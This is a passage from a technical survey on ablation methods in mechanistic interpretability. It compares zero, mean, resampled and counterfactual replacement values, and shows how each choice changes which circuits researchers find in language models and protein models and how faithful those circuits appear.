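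Drawing each replacement at random from pretraining text should also make cancellation harder, because the errors from A and B would change with every draw. Gao and colleagues found that circuits had much more trouble with randomly drawn values, which is consistent with this. It's weak evidence, though, since random draws add noise that could hurt a faithful circuit too.

### The same neurons under three replacements

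Pruning with zeros and pruning with means produce different circuits, so comparing the results mixes the effect of the replacement values with the effect of the search. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by ablating the same neurons in three ways. They investigated whether language models, like human brains, use separate parts for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

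They assembled 46 tasks across these four domains. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For each task, they estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed and selected the top 0.1%. They then ablated those neurons while the model did a different task. If the model is modular, accuracy should fall a lot when the two tasks belong to the same domain and only a little otherwise. The main experiment, on six models, used replacement values from the other prompt in each pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains.

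Han and colleagues repeated the ablations on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with zeros and with each neuron's mean over a corpus. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual value | Corpus mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
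| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The modularity finding holds because ablation does more damage within the domain than outside it in every row and under every method. Han and colleagues also made the reverse comparison, measuring how much each domain's tasks suffer when other domains' neurons are ablated, and found the same pattern. Only one of the 24 comparisons was not statistically significant. It was the reverse comparison for social reasoning using counterfactual values, the method they prefer.

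The size of the effect is much less stable. Averaged equally over the four domains, the within-domain drop is about 18.3 points with counterfactual values, 4.5 with means and 5.0 with zeros. Han and colleagues expected counterfactual values to cause a larger drop because they push the model towards the other prompt's answer instead of only withholding information. The way they selected neurons probably widens the gap. They used an estimate that multiplies the difference between a neuron's values on the two prompts by the effect on the output of a small change in the neuron. This estimate favours neurons for which a counterfactual swap should matter most and may miss neurons that matter in other ways.

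Some of the finer claims also depend on the replacement values. With counterfactual values, language neurons look far more specialised than any others. Ablating them does 49 times as much damage inside their domain as outside it, compared with 12 times for formal reasoning neurons. With means, formal reasoning neurons have the higher ratio, about 13 compared with 10 for language neurons. Under counterfactual values or zeros, ablating physical reasoning neurons damages their own domain more than twice as much as ablating social reasoning neurons damages theirs, but under means the damage is about equal.

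The comparison mildly supports Gross's remark. Zero and mean ablation both indicate that the neurons are specialised, and their average drops differ by only half a point. The differences are larger within single domains, where zeros do about twice as much damage as means for physical reasoning but less damage for formal reasoning. Han and colleagues don't name the corpus they used to compute the means. If it was general text, the agreement supports the remark for these neurons. But if it consisted of the task prompts, the means kept information that a pretraining mean would have removed, so the comparison doesn't test the remark.

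## Means over task prompts

Unlike a pretraining mean, a mean over the task's own prompts keeps what those prompts have in common, so an IOI circuit tested this way gets the sentence format from the replacement values and only has to pick the right name. Two different averages go by the name "task mean". With *X* for a random task prompt and π(*X*) for its counterfactual, Li and Janson define them as

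clean-task mean = E[*A*(*X*)]

counterfactual mean = E[*A*(π(*X*))]

The ABC mean is a counterfactual mean.

### What each mean keeps

IOI prompts use random names, so both means remove the information about which names a prompt contains. Both keep the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but only the clean-task mean also keeps the fact that some name has occurred twice.

The clean-task mean can also reveal which name was repeated. IOI prompts come in two orders. In an ABBA prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name first appears in the second name slot. In a BABA prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it first appears in the first slot. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on this position, not the name itself. When they replaced those heads' outputs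 with outputs signalling a different position, the fall in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the later heads that use the signal. It was less than 8% as large when the replacements came from prompts that repeated a different name in the same position.

A mean over ABBA prompts alone would therefore average away the names but keep the position, which is enough to work out the answer to any ABBA prompt. Suppose a head outputs −1 on ABBA prompts and +1 on BABA prompts. Its mean over ABBA prompts is −1, the correct value for every one of them. The mean is 0 only if the set has equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts. With 70 ABBA and 30 BABA prompts, it is −0.4, a weaker signal that points to the right answer on ABBA prompts and the wrong one on BABA prompts.

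| Information | Clean-task mean, ABBA only | Clean-task mean, even mix | ABC mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence format | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A name comes next | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Some name has occurred twice | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Where the repeated name first appeared | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Which names the prompt contains | Removed | Removed | Removed |

A mean over counterfactual prompts doesn't necessarily behave like the ABC mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses IOI counterfactuals that swap the roles of the two names, and addition counterfactuals that are other addition problems from the same batch. Both are ordinary task prompts, so their means keep nearly everything that a clean-task mean keeps.

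The choice between the two means may matter little for single components, since in Li and Janson's IOI tests both agreed almost equally well with paired resampling (rank correlations of 0.825 and 0.833). It could matter more when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, because many heads would then carry the same leftover information.

### Matching positions across prompts

A transformer computes an activation at every token, so anyone averaging over prompts needs a rule for which tokens to average together. With Wang and colleagues' separate means for each template and position, the replacement value at position *i* of template *k* is

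μ(*k*, *i*) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*x*, *i*)

where the sum runs over that template's *n* ABC prompts. Names, places and objects are all single tokens, so position *i* has the same grammatical role in every prompt from the template, and the mean preserves that role.

Averaging by position without separating the templates can mix different kinds of token even when the sentences are similar. The fourth token is "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" but "and" in "Then, Scott and Jeremy went to the hospital. Jeremy gave a snack to", because the comma after "Then" is a separate token. The mean at that position averages the activations for a name and a conjunction, giving a value that neither sentence produces. Inserting it removes grammatical information that the researcher wanted to keep, so the circuit's score may fall for reasons unrelated to choosing a name.

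Counting token positions from the end fixes this pair, because the two sentences line up from the first name onward. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses this rule for arithmetic problems written in several formats. The rule fails when the difference in length comes late in the sentence. If "a drink" becomes "a bottle of milk", every name moves two tokens further from the end.

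*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts token positions from the start of the prompt. Its mean for position *i* averages over every counterfactual prompt with at least *i* tokens, and any position beyond the longest of those prompts gets an average over all positions. Some of its tasks are multiple-choice science questions of varying length, so the same position can fall in the question for one prompt and in the answer options for another. The means for late positions also average over fewer prompts. Even so, the accuracy drops correlated closely with those from zero ablation (0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks). The paper's conclusions therefore don't depend on the choice between zeros and this mean, but the comparison doesn't show how a better-aligned mean would behave.

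A more careful approach matches tokens by role. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) label stretches of each prompt by function, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject despite their different lengths. They use the labels to combine importance scores across prompts, but the same labels could define one mean per role. The roles must come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues treat ABBA and BABA prompts as separate datasets. If the two were merged, both opening names would have to share a label, which would mix their signals.

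Averaging ABBA and BABA prompts together blurs the names' roles, but this is partly desirable for a clean-task mean because it also removes the answer. Averaging them separately keeps the roles distinct but preserves the position of the repeated name, which reveals the answer. The ABC mean avoids this trade-off because no name repeats, so the two opening names don't have different roles.

Separate means for each position don't reliably give better scores, either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They compared an ordinary mean with position-specific means by measuring circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Position-specific means gave a higher error in five of seven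 combinations of model and task, the same error in one and a lower error in one. The largest change was on Greater-Than, a task in which the model continues sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the error on this task rose from 19% to 41%.

That increase probably isn't sampling noise, because it is about nine times the standard deviation that Méloux and colleagues measured when they resampled the prompts for the same model and task under their default settings. Blurred roles probably didn't cause it either, because Greater-Than prompts normally all come from one template. However, the search ran separately for each kind of mean, and the two resulting circuits shared only about 30% of their combined edges. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from the mean itself and how much came from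 the search finding a different circuit.

### The number of prompts in the mean

A mean over four prompts typically differs from the true average by half as much as a single prompt does, and a mean over 100 prompts by a tenth as much.

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed, changed only the number of ABC prompts, and found that the circuit's score rises with that number. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. That figure therefore partly reflects a noisy mean, and a more precise mean gives the same circuit a higher score.

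Wang and colleagues' evaluation used around seven ABC prompts per template, according to Miller and colleagues. This small number may have been an accident, because the released code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates, so requesting 100 prompts gives each template about seven.

Miller and colleagues' explanation, that noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers, is plausible but doesn't fully account for a fall in the average logit difference. A mean over a few prompts about Gary, Nora and Naomi should raise the scores of those three names, but the logit difference for the example prompt compares only Mary and John. Noise that favours Mary over John would raise the logit difference when Mary is the right answer and lower it equally when John is, so its direct effect should cancel over many prompts. To lower the average, the noise has to act indirectly.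 It might make the circuit's attention heads attend to the wrong words, or it might enlarge the residual stream, so that the final normalisation shrinks every logit difference.

The simplest test is to compare the scores of names in the ABC set with those of similar names outside it. If the hypothesis is right, Gary, Nora and Naomi should score higher, and their advantage should shrink as the set grows. Researchers could also start from a precise mean and add random noise that is as large as the sampling error but unrelated to any name. If faithfulness falls just as far, the particular names aren't responsible. It would also help to redraw the ABC set many times at each size and average the shortfall. If the curvature argument is right, this average should be proportional to 1/*n* for small errors, so doubling the number of prompts should halve it.

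### Why BABA prompts score higher

In the same experiment, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit consistently recovered more of the logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. But the full GPT-2 small model was more accurate on ABBA prompts in Haklay and colleagues' data, at 92.5% compared with 87.1% on BABA prompts.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a similar gap with paired resampling, so the gap doesn't depend on using means. They searched for circuits on a mixture of both orders, kept the top 5% of edges, and scored each circuit on each order separately. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

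| Model and search method | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 small, patching each edge in turn | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The two larger models don't show GPT-2 small's advantage on BABA prompts. When Rai and colleagues searched GPT-2 small on BABA prompts alone by patching each edge, they found a circuit that scored 0.93 on ABBA prompts and 0.94 on BABA prompts. So a circuit of the same size can handle both orders, but the search on mixed prompts didn't find it. These results don't explain why the original IOI circuit does better on BABA prompts, but they do mean that its overall score depends on how many prompts of each order the test set contains.

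### Sampling error in later studies

Recent papers use very different numbers of prompts. Haklay and colleagues averaged over 16 examples to test for gender bias in how a model resolves pronouns. The examples covered male and female pronouns, in sentences that fit the stereotype about a profession and sentences that went against it. The team chose a mean because any single kind of counterfactual would have isolated only part of the circuit. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), which studies how models keep track of objects moved between boxes, averages each head over 500 random examples from the same dataset. If the prompts vary equally in both cases, the typical error of the 16-example mean is between five and six times that of the 500-example mean.

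Most published measurements of sampling error concern the prompts used to search for a circuit, not those used to compute the mean. Méloux and colleagues created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it with replacement, then searched for a circuit on each version. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over all models and tasks, and 0.67 for IOI on GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

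*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each of three tasks and compared the resulting circuits. It confirmed that EAP-IG circuits change with the sample and proposed a variant whose circuits change less and are similarly faithful. It also reported that different templates activate different circuits, so it searched each template separately.

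Both designs change the prompts for the whole search, so they can't show how much of the instability comes from the replacement values. Méloux and colleagues' resampling would also work for the mean. A researcher could hold the circuit and test prompts fixed, redraw the reference prompts 100 times, and report the spread of the faithfulness score. This would extend Miller and colleagues' experiment by showing how much the score varies between reference sets of the same size.

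### What a paper needs to state

Readers can't reproduce a mean ablation result if they know only that each activation was replaced with its mean over the dataset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines mean ablation over "a dataset 𝒟" and uses the same symbol for the data on which it scores the circuit. This suggests a clean-task mean, but another team would need to know exactly which prompts were averaged. The study of objects in boxes used "500 random examples in the same dataset", which gives the source and number of examples but not whether each position has its own mean.

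A paper should say whether the reference prompts are clean or counterfactual and, if counterfactual, exactly what the change to each prompt removes. It should give the mix of answers, word orders and templates, since an uneven mix can leave part of the answer in the mean. It should also explain how it matches positions between prompts and what it inserts where there is no match. Finally, it should report how many prompts are averaged into each mean, because "100 prompts" can describe one mean over 100 prompts or 15 means over about seven each, and on IOI those give different scores.

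A paper that uses a clean-task mean should also report whether the reference prompts overlap with the test prompts. If a test prompt is one of seven in its own mean, a seventh of the replacement value comes from the activation the ablation is supposed to remove. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* avoids this by averaging over a large set of problems excluded from the evaluation. Releasing the reference prompts, or the code and random seed that generate them, would let other researchers recompute the same mean.

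## Counterfactual pairs

Paired resampling needs a counterfactual map *π*, which gives every clean prompt *x* a partner *π(x)*. To ablate component *A* at token position *i*, the researcher replaces *A(x, i)* with *A(π(x), i)*.

Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task, which is why MIB fixes the partner of every example in advance.

### Matching token by token

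The replacement uses the same position *i* in both prompts, so that position must have the same role in each. Suppose a researcher changes "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to a name that the model splits into three tokens. Every later word moves two places to the right, and the second "John" receives the activation from "store". The output would probably change a lot, but for reasons unrelated to who gets the drink.

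Only two prompts have to line up, which is easier than aligning a whole dataset for a mean, but whether they do depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Mueller and colleagues use only names that are a single token in all of their models. They leave Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the arithmetic part of the circuit benchmark because those models split numbers into digits. Their science questions, from the ARC dataset, share no token-level template, so they drop the counterfactual prompts that change a question's meaning and keep those that reorder or relabel the answer options. Both prompts in an ARC pair therefore contain the same question, and the ablation does not remove what the model computes from the question alone.

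In GPT-style models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so every activation before the first changed token is identical in the two prompts. Replacing one of these activations with its counterpart has no effect, whether or not it belongs to the circuit. For example, Rai and colleagues study prompts that list several entities with their attributes and then ask about one of them. Their counterfactual prompt changes only the identifier in the final query, to one that isn't in the list. The ablation leaves intact everything the model computed while reading the list, so a circuit can score well without including any of those computations.

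### Noise instead of a partner

Some early studies avoided the matching problem by adding random noise to the vectors of the prompt's key tokens, so there was no second prompt to align. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length. With each method, they ran the model on the altered input, restored the clean activations of one part of the model at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered.

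Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they restored MLP blocks in groups of five adjacent layers, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that those layers retrieve the fact. The peak was hardly visible with token replacement. Across different group sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as token replacement did.

The methods also picked out different heads on IOI, and neither came close to recovering the whole circuit. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output and three of the four that steer attention away from the repeated name. Noise detected none of the copying heads and two of the four others, but it also found a head that token replacement missed, which detects repeated names.

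Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Under noise, one head that helps with IOI appeared to hurt performance, and it mostly stopped attending to the earlier mention of the name. They call this evidence tentative. They also don't claim that noise always exaggerates peaks, since token replacement gave sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks in another model. They still recommend token replacement because it uses ordinary prompts that the model can process normally.

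### Neutral and rival partners

A neutral partner has no right answer, as with the ABC prompts, while a rival partner has one that differs from the clean prompt's. If a researcher replaces every activation with the partner's, the model gives the output it would give on the partner. That output should favour neither answer if the partner is neutral, but it favours the wrong answer for the clean prompt if the partner is a rival. Partial ablations with a rival partner push in the same direction, a problem that Li and Janson call spoofing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, describes this push towards the opposite answer as the purpose of patching in its circuit track.

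The two kinds of partner give the empty circuit different scores. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. A neutral partner might have a logit difference of 0, and a rival partner −4. Rearranging the faithfulness formula gives the circuit's own logit difference:

*m(C)* = *m(∅)* + faithfulness × (*m(M)* − *m(∅)*)

| Faithfulness | Logit difference, neutral partner | Logit difference, rival partner |
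|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 |

A circuit that recovers a quarter of the effect already gives the right answer with a neutral partner, but with a rival partner it must recover more than half. Accuracy can therefore differ sharply between the two partners even when faithfulness is the same. In a real model, faithfulness will usually differ too, because components interact.

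A rival partner works as intended only if the model answers it correctly. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers all of MIB's original multiple-choice questions about colours correctly, but only 52% of them when the option labels are random letters instead of A to D. In many pairs with a random-letter partner, the partner's activations therefore don't encode the rival answer the researcher intended.

Researchers can filter such pairs out. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close nested brackets in code, created many candidate partners by replacing a single open bracket with a double one at different positions. It kept a candidate only if the model, when given it, scored the rival token above the clean prompt's answer. However, the resulting circuit describes only the cases in which the partner behaves as planned.

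### The Sports Players circuit

The sports example from Miller and colleagues shows how harsh an ablation can be when the partner prompt supports a rival answer. They give Pythia-2.8B prompts that first state that Tiger Woods plays golf, then name another athlete and leave the sport blank. A clean prompt might name Phil Simms, who played football, and its partner might name Babe Ruth, who played baseball. They count the model's answer as correct if the right sport gets the highest score among football, baseball and basketball.

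As described earlier, ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy with means and 0% with paired resampling. The 0% is not evidence about the circuit, because when every activation comes from the Babe Ruth prompt, the model is effectively running on that prompt, and "football" would be the wrong answer.

The result for the circuit is more informative. When Miller and colleagues left the published Sports Players circuit running and ablated everything else with paired resampling, accuracy stayed at 0%, so the clean information flowing through the circuit almost never outweighed the partner's information flowing through everything else. The circuit may still have contributed. In the worked example above, a circuit that recovers 40% of the effect would also score 0% with rival partners, because its logit difference would be −0.8 on every prompt. Comparing the Sports Players circuit's logit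 difference with the ablated model's would show whether the circuit nearly outweighed the partner's information or had no effect.

Nanda and colleagues, who published the circuit in 2023, wanted to find where the model looks up an athlete's sport, not to list everything it needs to produce the answer. Miller and colleagues say explicitly that their 0% result doesn't negate the original study's hypothesis. It would count against the stronger claim that these connections alone can produce the right answer whatever the rest of the model is doing.

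### Two versions of the ABC prompts

An ABC ablation on IOI can mean different things in different papers. Wang and colleagues replace all three names with unrelated ones, while Mueller and colleagues replace only the second mention of the repeated name. The table shows both versions, and some of MIB's other counterfactuals, for a prompt whose name slots contain Mary, John and John.

| Partner | Names in order | Right answer |
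|---|---|---|
| ABC, Wang and colleagues | Gary, Nora, Naomi | None |
| ABC, MIB | Mary, John, Bob | None |
| Random names | Gary, Nora, Nora | Gary |
| First two names exchanged | John, Mary, John | Mary |
| Last name changed to Mary | Mary, John, Mary | John |
| Both of the last two changes | John, Mary, Mary | John |

Both ABC partners are neutral, but they preserve different information. With MIB's version, components outside the circuit still carry the names Mary and John, so the circuit only has to favor one over the other. With the original version, those components carry Gary and Nora, so the circuit also has to supply the clean names.

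The versions also test different heads. In the IOI circuit, some heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", where later heads use it to detect that the name repeats. MIB's ABC partner is identical to the clean prompt up to "went", so replacing those heads' outputs at "went" with the partner's has no effect. A search using these partners therefore gives no evidence for including that step, even if the model depends on it. The original ABC partner changes the first two names, so a search using it can detect the step.

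Exchanging the first two names gives a partner that is neither neutral nor a rival, because Mary is still the right answer. That may seem too mild to do much damage, but the repeated name is now in the first slot instead of the second. The four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name pass on both its position and its identity. Mueller and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from several partners and fitted the resulting logit difference:

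logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × *position* + 0.768 × *name*

Each signal is +1 if it matches the clean prompt and −1 if it is reversed. When both signals match, the prediction is 2.82. Replacing the four heads' outputs with those from a prompt where the first two names are swapped reverses only the position signal, and the prediction falls to −1.19. The model should now rank John above Mary, although Mary is the right answer to both prompts. Replacing the whole model's activations with those from the swapped prompt would still leave Mary ranked above John.

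(The paper's text describes changing only the last name as reversing the name signal and keeping the position. In its own example, that change reverses both, and the combination of the two exchanges reverses only the name. Anyone reusing these pairs should go by the example prompts, not the labels.)

MIB's arithmetic counterfactuals isolate different steps in the same way. For the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the main experiments use a counterfactual that replaces both numbers with random ones, such as 42 and 29. Other counterfactuals change one digit, turning 27 into 24 or 47. Two more change which columns carry. Using 21 and 60 removes the carry from the ones column, and using 77 and 64 adds a carry from the tens column. Random numbers change almost everything except the problem's format. Changing 27 to 24 keeps the second number and both tens digits, so a circuit can omit much of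 the processing of those digits without losing faithfulness.

Rai and colleagues also pair arithmetic prompts with an unrelated sum, but they describe it as only a source of unusual activations. It is still an ordinary sum with its own answer, so it can compete with the clean prompt.

### The confounded carry digit

One of MIB's experiments shows how a plausible pair can mislead. The benchmark's second track tests whether a chosen part of an activation stores a particular variable. Researchers replace that part with its value from the paired input and check whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. For addition, the hypothesis was that models store a carry, which is 1 when the ones digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

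Some pairs change the carry but keep the tens digits fixed, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. The first sum has a carry, and its answer is 92. Without the carry, the algorithm would give 82, so the test counts 82 as a success. The main text describes these pairs as not changing the carry, but the example and the appendix show that they do. In Llama-3.1 8B, replacing activations at the last token in the middle layers seemed to locate the carry.

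However, 82 is also the right answer to 11 + 71. An activation that stored the tens digit of the answer, and nothing about a carry, would also pass the test. In these pairs, the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry changes, so passing the test doesn't show which of the two the activation stores.

Pairing sums at random makes it possible to distinguish removing the carry from copying the tens digit. For example, if 17 + 25 = 42 is paired with 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry from the first sum should give 32, while copying the tens digit from the second would give 72. With random partners, the Llama result failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the earlier success probably came from copying the tens digit.

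The benchmark's main results average scores over the two kinds of pair. Llama's best layer reached 65% on that average, but the separate results don't support treating this as partial success in finding the carry. They also don't prove that Llama has no carry variable. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether it has none or stores one in a form that these methods can't isolate.

### Four ways to disrupt a protein repeat

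Results from paired resampling would be hard to generalise if every change of partner gave a different circuit. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in models trained on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids in which the same segment often occurs twice, sometimes with mutations. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to fill it in using the other.

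They mainly studied ESM-3, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. It filled in the hidden amino acid correctly 99% of the time on natural proteins with identical repeats and 79% of the time when the copies differed. Each amino acid is one token, so substitutions never shift later positions. The partner leaves the copy with the hidden amino acid intact and disrupts the other one. The team searched for circuits using four kinds of partner:

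| Strategy | Change to the other copy |
|---|---|
| Similar substitution | Replace every amino acid with the one that evolution most readily exchanges for it |
| Dissimilar substitution | Replace half of the amino acids with their least likely substitutes |
| Permutation | Shuffle the amino acids |
| Masking | Hide every amino acid |

Before the search, the team checked that each change disrupted the repeat specifically. Making the same change to a control segment equally far away on the other side did much less damage. Changing only 20% of the other copy also had a weaker effect, so they excluded partners with this smaller change from the search.

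They then took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness with each strategy. On repeats with mutations, similar substitution gave the smallest circuits, which averaged 158 of the model's 1,152 attention heads and 46 MLP blocks. On identical repeats, dissimilar substitution needed about as many components.

The smaller circuits were mostly subsets of the larger ones. Pomerants and colleagues measured this with cross-recall, the fraction of one circuit's components that a search with another kind of partner also finds. Searches with the other three kinds of partner recovered most of the components found with similar substitution, especially on repeats with mutations, and also found others.

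Cross-faithfulness tests whether the extra components in the larger circuits matter. Pomerants and colleagues took a circuit found with one kind of partner, ablated everything outside it using another kind, and compared its score with that of the circuit found using the second kind. The scores were similar, and the small circuits remained faithful even with partners that had produced larger ones. They conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's size more than which mechanism it captures. This suggests that many of the extra components were included because of a worse ranking and weren't necessary for the task.

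The agreement is more convincing because the test can detect real differences. When the same team compared tasks instead of partners, circuits found on identical repeats didn't fully recover performance on repeats with mutations.

Replacing amino acids with similar ones might also have favoured neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids, and the researchers later interpreted such neurons as biological features. To check this, they repeated the neuron search with permuted partners. The new search recovered 83% of the original neurons, but only 73.5% of the original neurons that had been matched to biological concepts. Most of the biological finding therefore doesn't depend on the substitution rule, though the lower recovery rate could reflect a small bias.

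All four strategies remove the match between the two copies, but they differ in what they put in its place. Masking a copy gives the model no alternative answer, while substitution may suggest a wrong amino acid at the position that matters. The study is good evidence that such differences needn't change the mechanism a search finds. It doesn't cover cases like the two ABC prompts, where one partner preserves information that the other removes.

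Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models when they varied how common the prompts' tokens were instead of the type of partner. The models had to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence, such as completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Searches with rare and common tokens found different circuits, but the circuits worked on each other's prompts. In four of the five models, the components shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The team also trained small models to switch between two rules, and the same tests correctly found different mechanisms. Two circuits with different connections may therefore implement the same computation, and researchers have to test each on the other's prompts to find out.

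A circuit found from one pair can also fail badly on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives an example from GPT-2, using pairs that change whether a noun is singular or plural. One pair changes "senators" to "senator", while another changes "parent" to "parents" later in the sentence, after a different noun. On the second pair, that pair's own circuit gave a probability difference of 0.07 in the intended direction, while the first pair's circuit gave −0.22, in the wrong direction. This is a single example, and circuits found from one pair are likely to be noisy, but both pairs would normally count as tests of subject-verb agreement.

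### Behaviour without a natural partner

These tasks suit paired resampling because the answer is one token and the researcher knows which detail determines it. For many other behaviours, the prompt has no obvious partner. If a model replies tactfully to an angry customer, a less angry message might serve as the partner, but it will probably differ in wording and length. The two replies can also start with the same token and diverge only several sentences later. There may be no single rival answer to score, and once the replies diverge, their later positions no longer match.

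One workaround is to turn an open question into a multiple-choice one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", and adds an instruction to both to reply with one of five listed countries or "unknown". This makes the next token differ meaningfully between the prompts. But the model now has to choose a country from a list instead of producing one without being given options. The ablation also keeps most of the information about the options, because both prompts contain the same list.

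Changing only one detail can also be hard when a prompt expresses it many times. Rai and colleagues faced a simple case of this with prompts that repeat a pattern of letters. They changed the key letters in every repetition, because changing only the last would have left the pattern visible in the earlier ones. An angry customer message may express its tone in every sentence, through word choice, punctuation and what the customer mentions. Rewriting one sentence leaves most of the anger in the partner prompt, but rewriting them all changes much more than the tone.

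## Whether one reference measures importance better than the others

Researchers who have compared ablation methods disagree about whether any of them is right in general. Miller and colleagues think the question has no answer until someone specifies the task more exactly, because the ablation is part of the specification. Redwood Research favours replacement values that the network produces on some input. Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation, which uses a constant chosen to do the least damage.

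### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues make their case with X-Proportion, the tiny compiled transformer mentioned earlier. At each position, it outputs the fraction of the characters so far that are "x". The attention head in its second layer depends on each token's position in the sequence, which it gets from a position signal in the input. That signal is the same for every prompt, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy, and the edge that carries it looks unnecessary. The same edge looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the signal.

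Both results describe the model correctly. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out positions, which the prompts alone don't determine. Mueller and colleagues give a similar example for IOI. If the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. They add that the choice of metric affects the task in the same way.

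This position is not entirely relativist, because a clear enough question may have a correct kind of ablation. Gross suggested this in the exchange with Miller described earlier, and Miller agreed that this was what the paper had meant. Deciding what to treat as given when studying a circuit largely determines the reference distribution.

The argument explains why references that keep different information disagree, as web text and ABC prompts do. It is less helpful for explaining differences between methods that use the same distribution. A mean over IOI prompts and a random draw from those prompts both discard everything specific to the clean prompt, so the task should be much the same with either. Yet in Li and Janson's tests on IOI, random draws did 38% more damage than means, averaged over components. Some of that damage must come from what the replacement adds, as Miller's own remark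 about resampled values biasing the model also implies.

### Values the network actually produces

Redwood prefers random draws because they keep the usual properties of a component's activations. Mueller and colleagues cite a version of this argument for counterfactual inputs, which only set components to values they would really take.

In an appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research gives three objections to ablating with zeros or means. One is that the component may never produce either value.

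An unfamiliar value can also push the output in an arbitrary direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions happen to be larger when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on data where the model's predictions are usually too high, which makes the component look useful, and reduces the error where they are usually too low.

The remaining objection to zeros and means is that they remove variation. Redwood Research imagines a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but it uses module 3 if module 2 is inactive. Zeroing module 2 therefore activates module 3, so performance hardly falls and module 2 looks irrelevant. Resampling module 2 keeps it active but makes its output carry the wrong information, so performance drops.

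Redwood calls this example somewhat unrealistic, but it's useful because the two methods give opposite answers and both are defensible. Resampling correctly shows that the model uses the information in module 2, and zeroing that it can manage without it. Optimal ablation would give the same answer as zeroing here, since zero is a constant that does little damage.

### Real values in unreal combinations

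A resampled value may be realistic for its own component, but the rest of the network is still processing the clean prompt. In an earlier example, two components were always both 2 or both 6. Keeping the first at 2 and resampling the second can give 2 and 6, a combination no input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a version of this for the coordinates of a single activation. Imagine that the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, one activation is at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

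√(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r*

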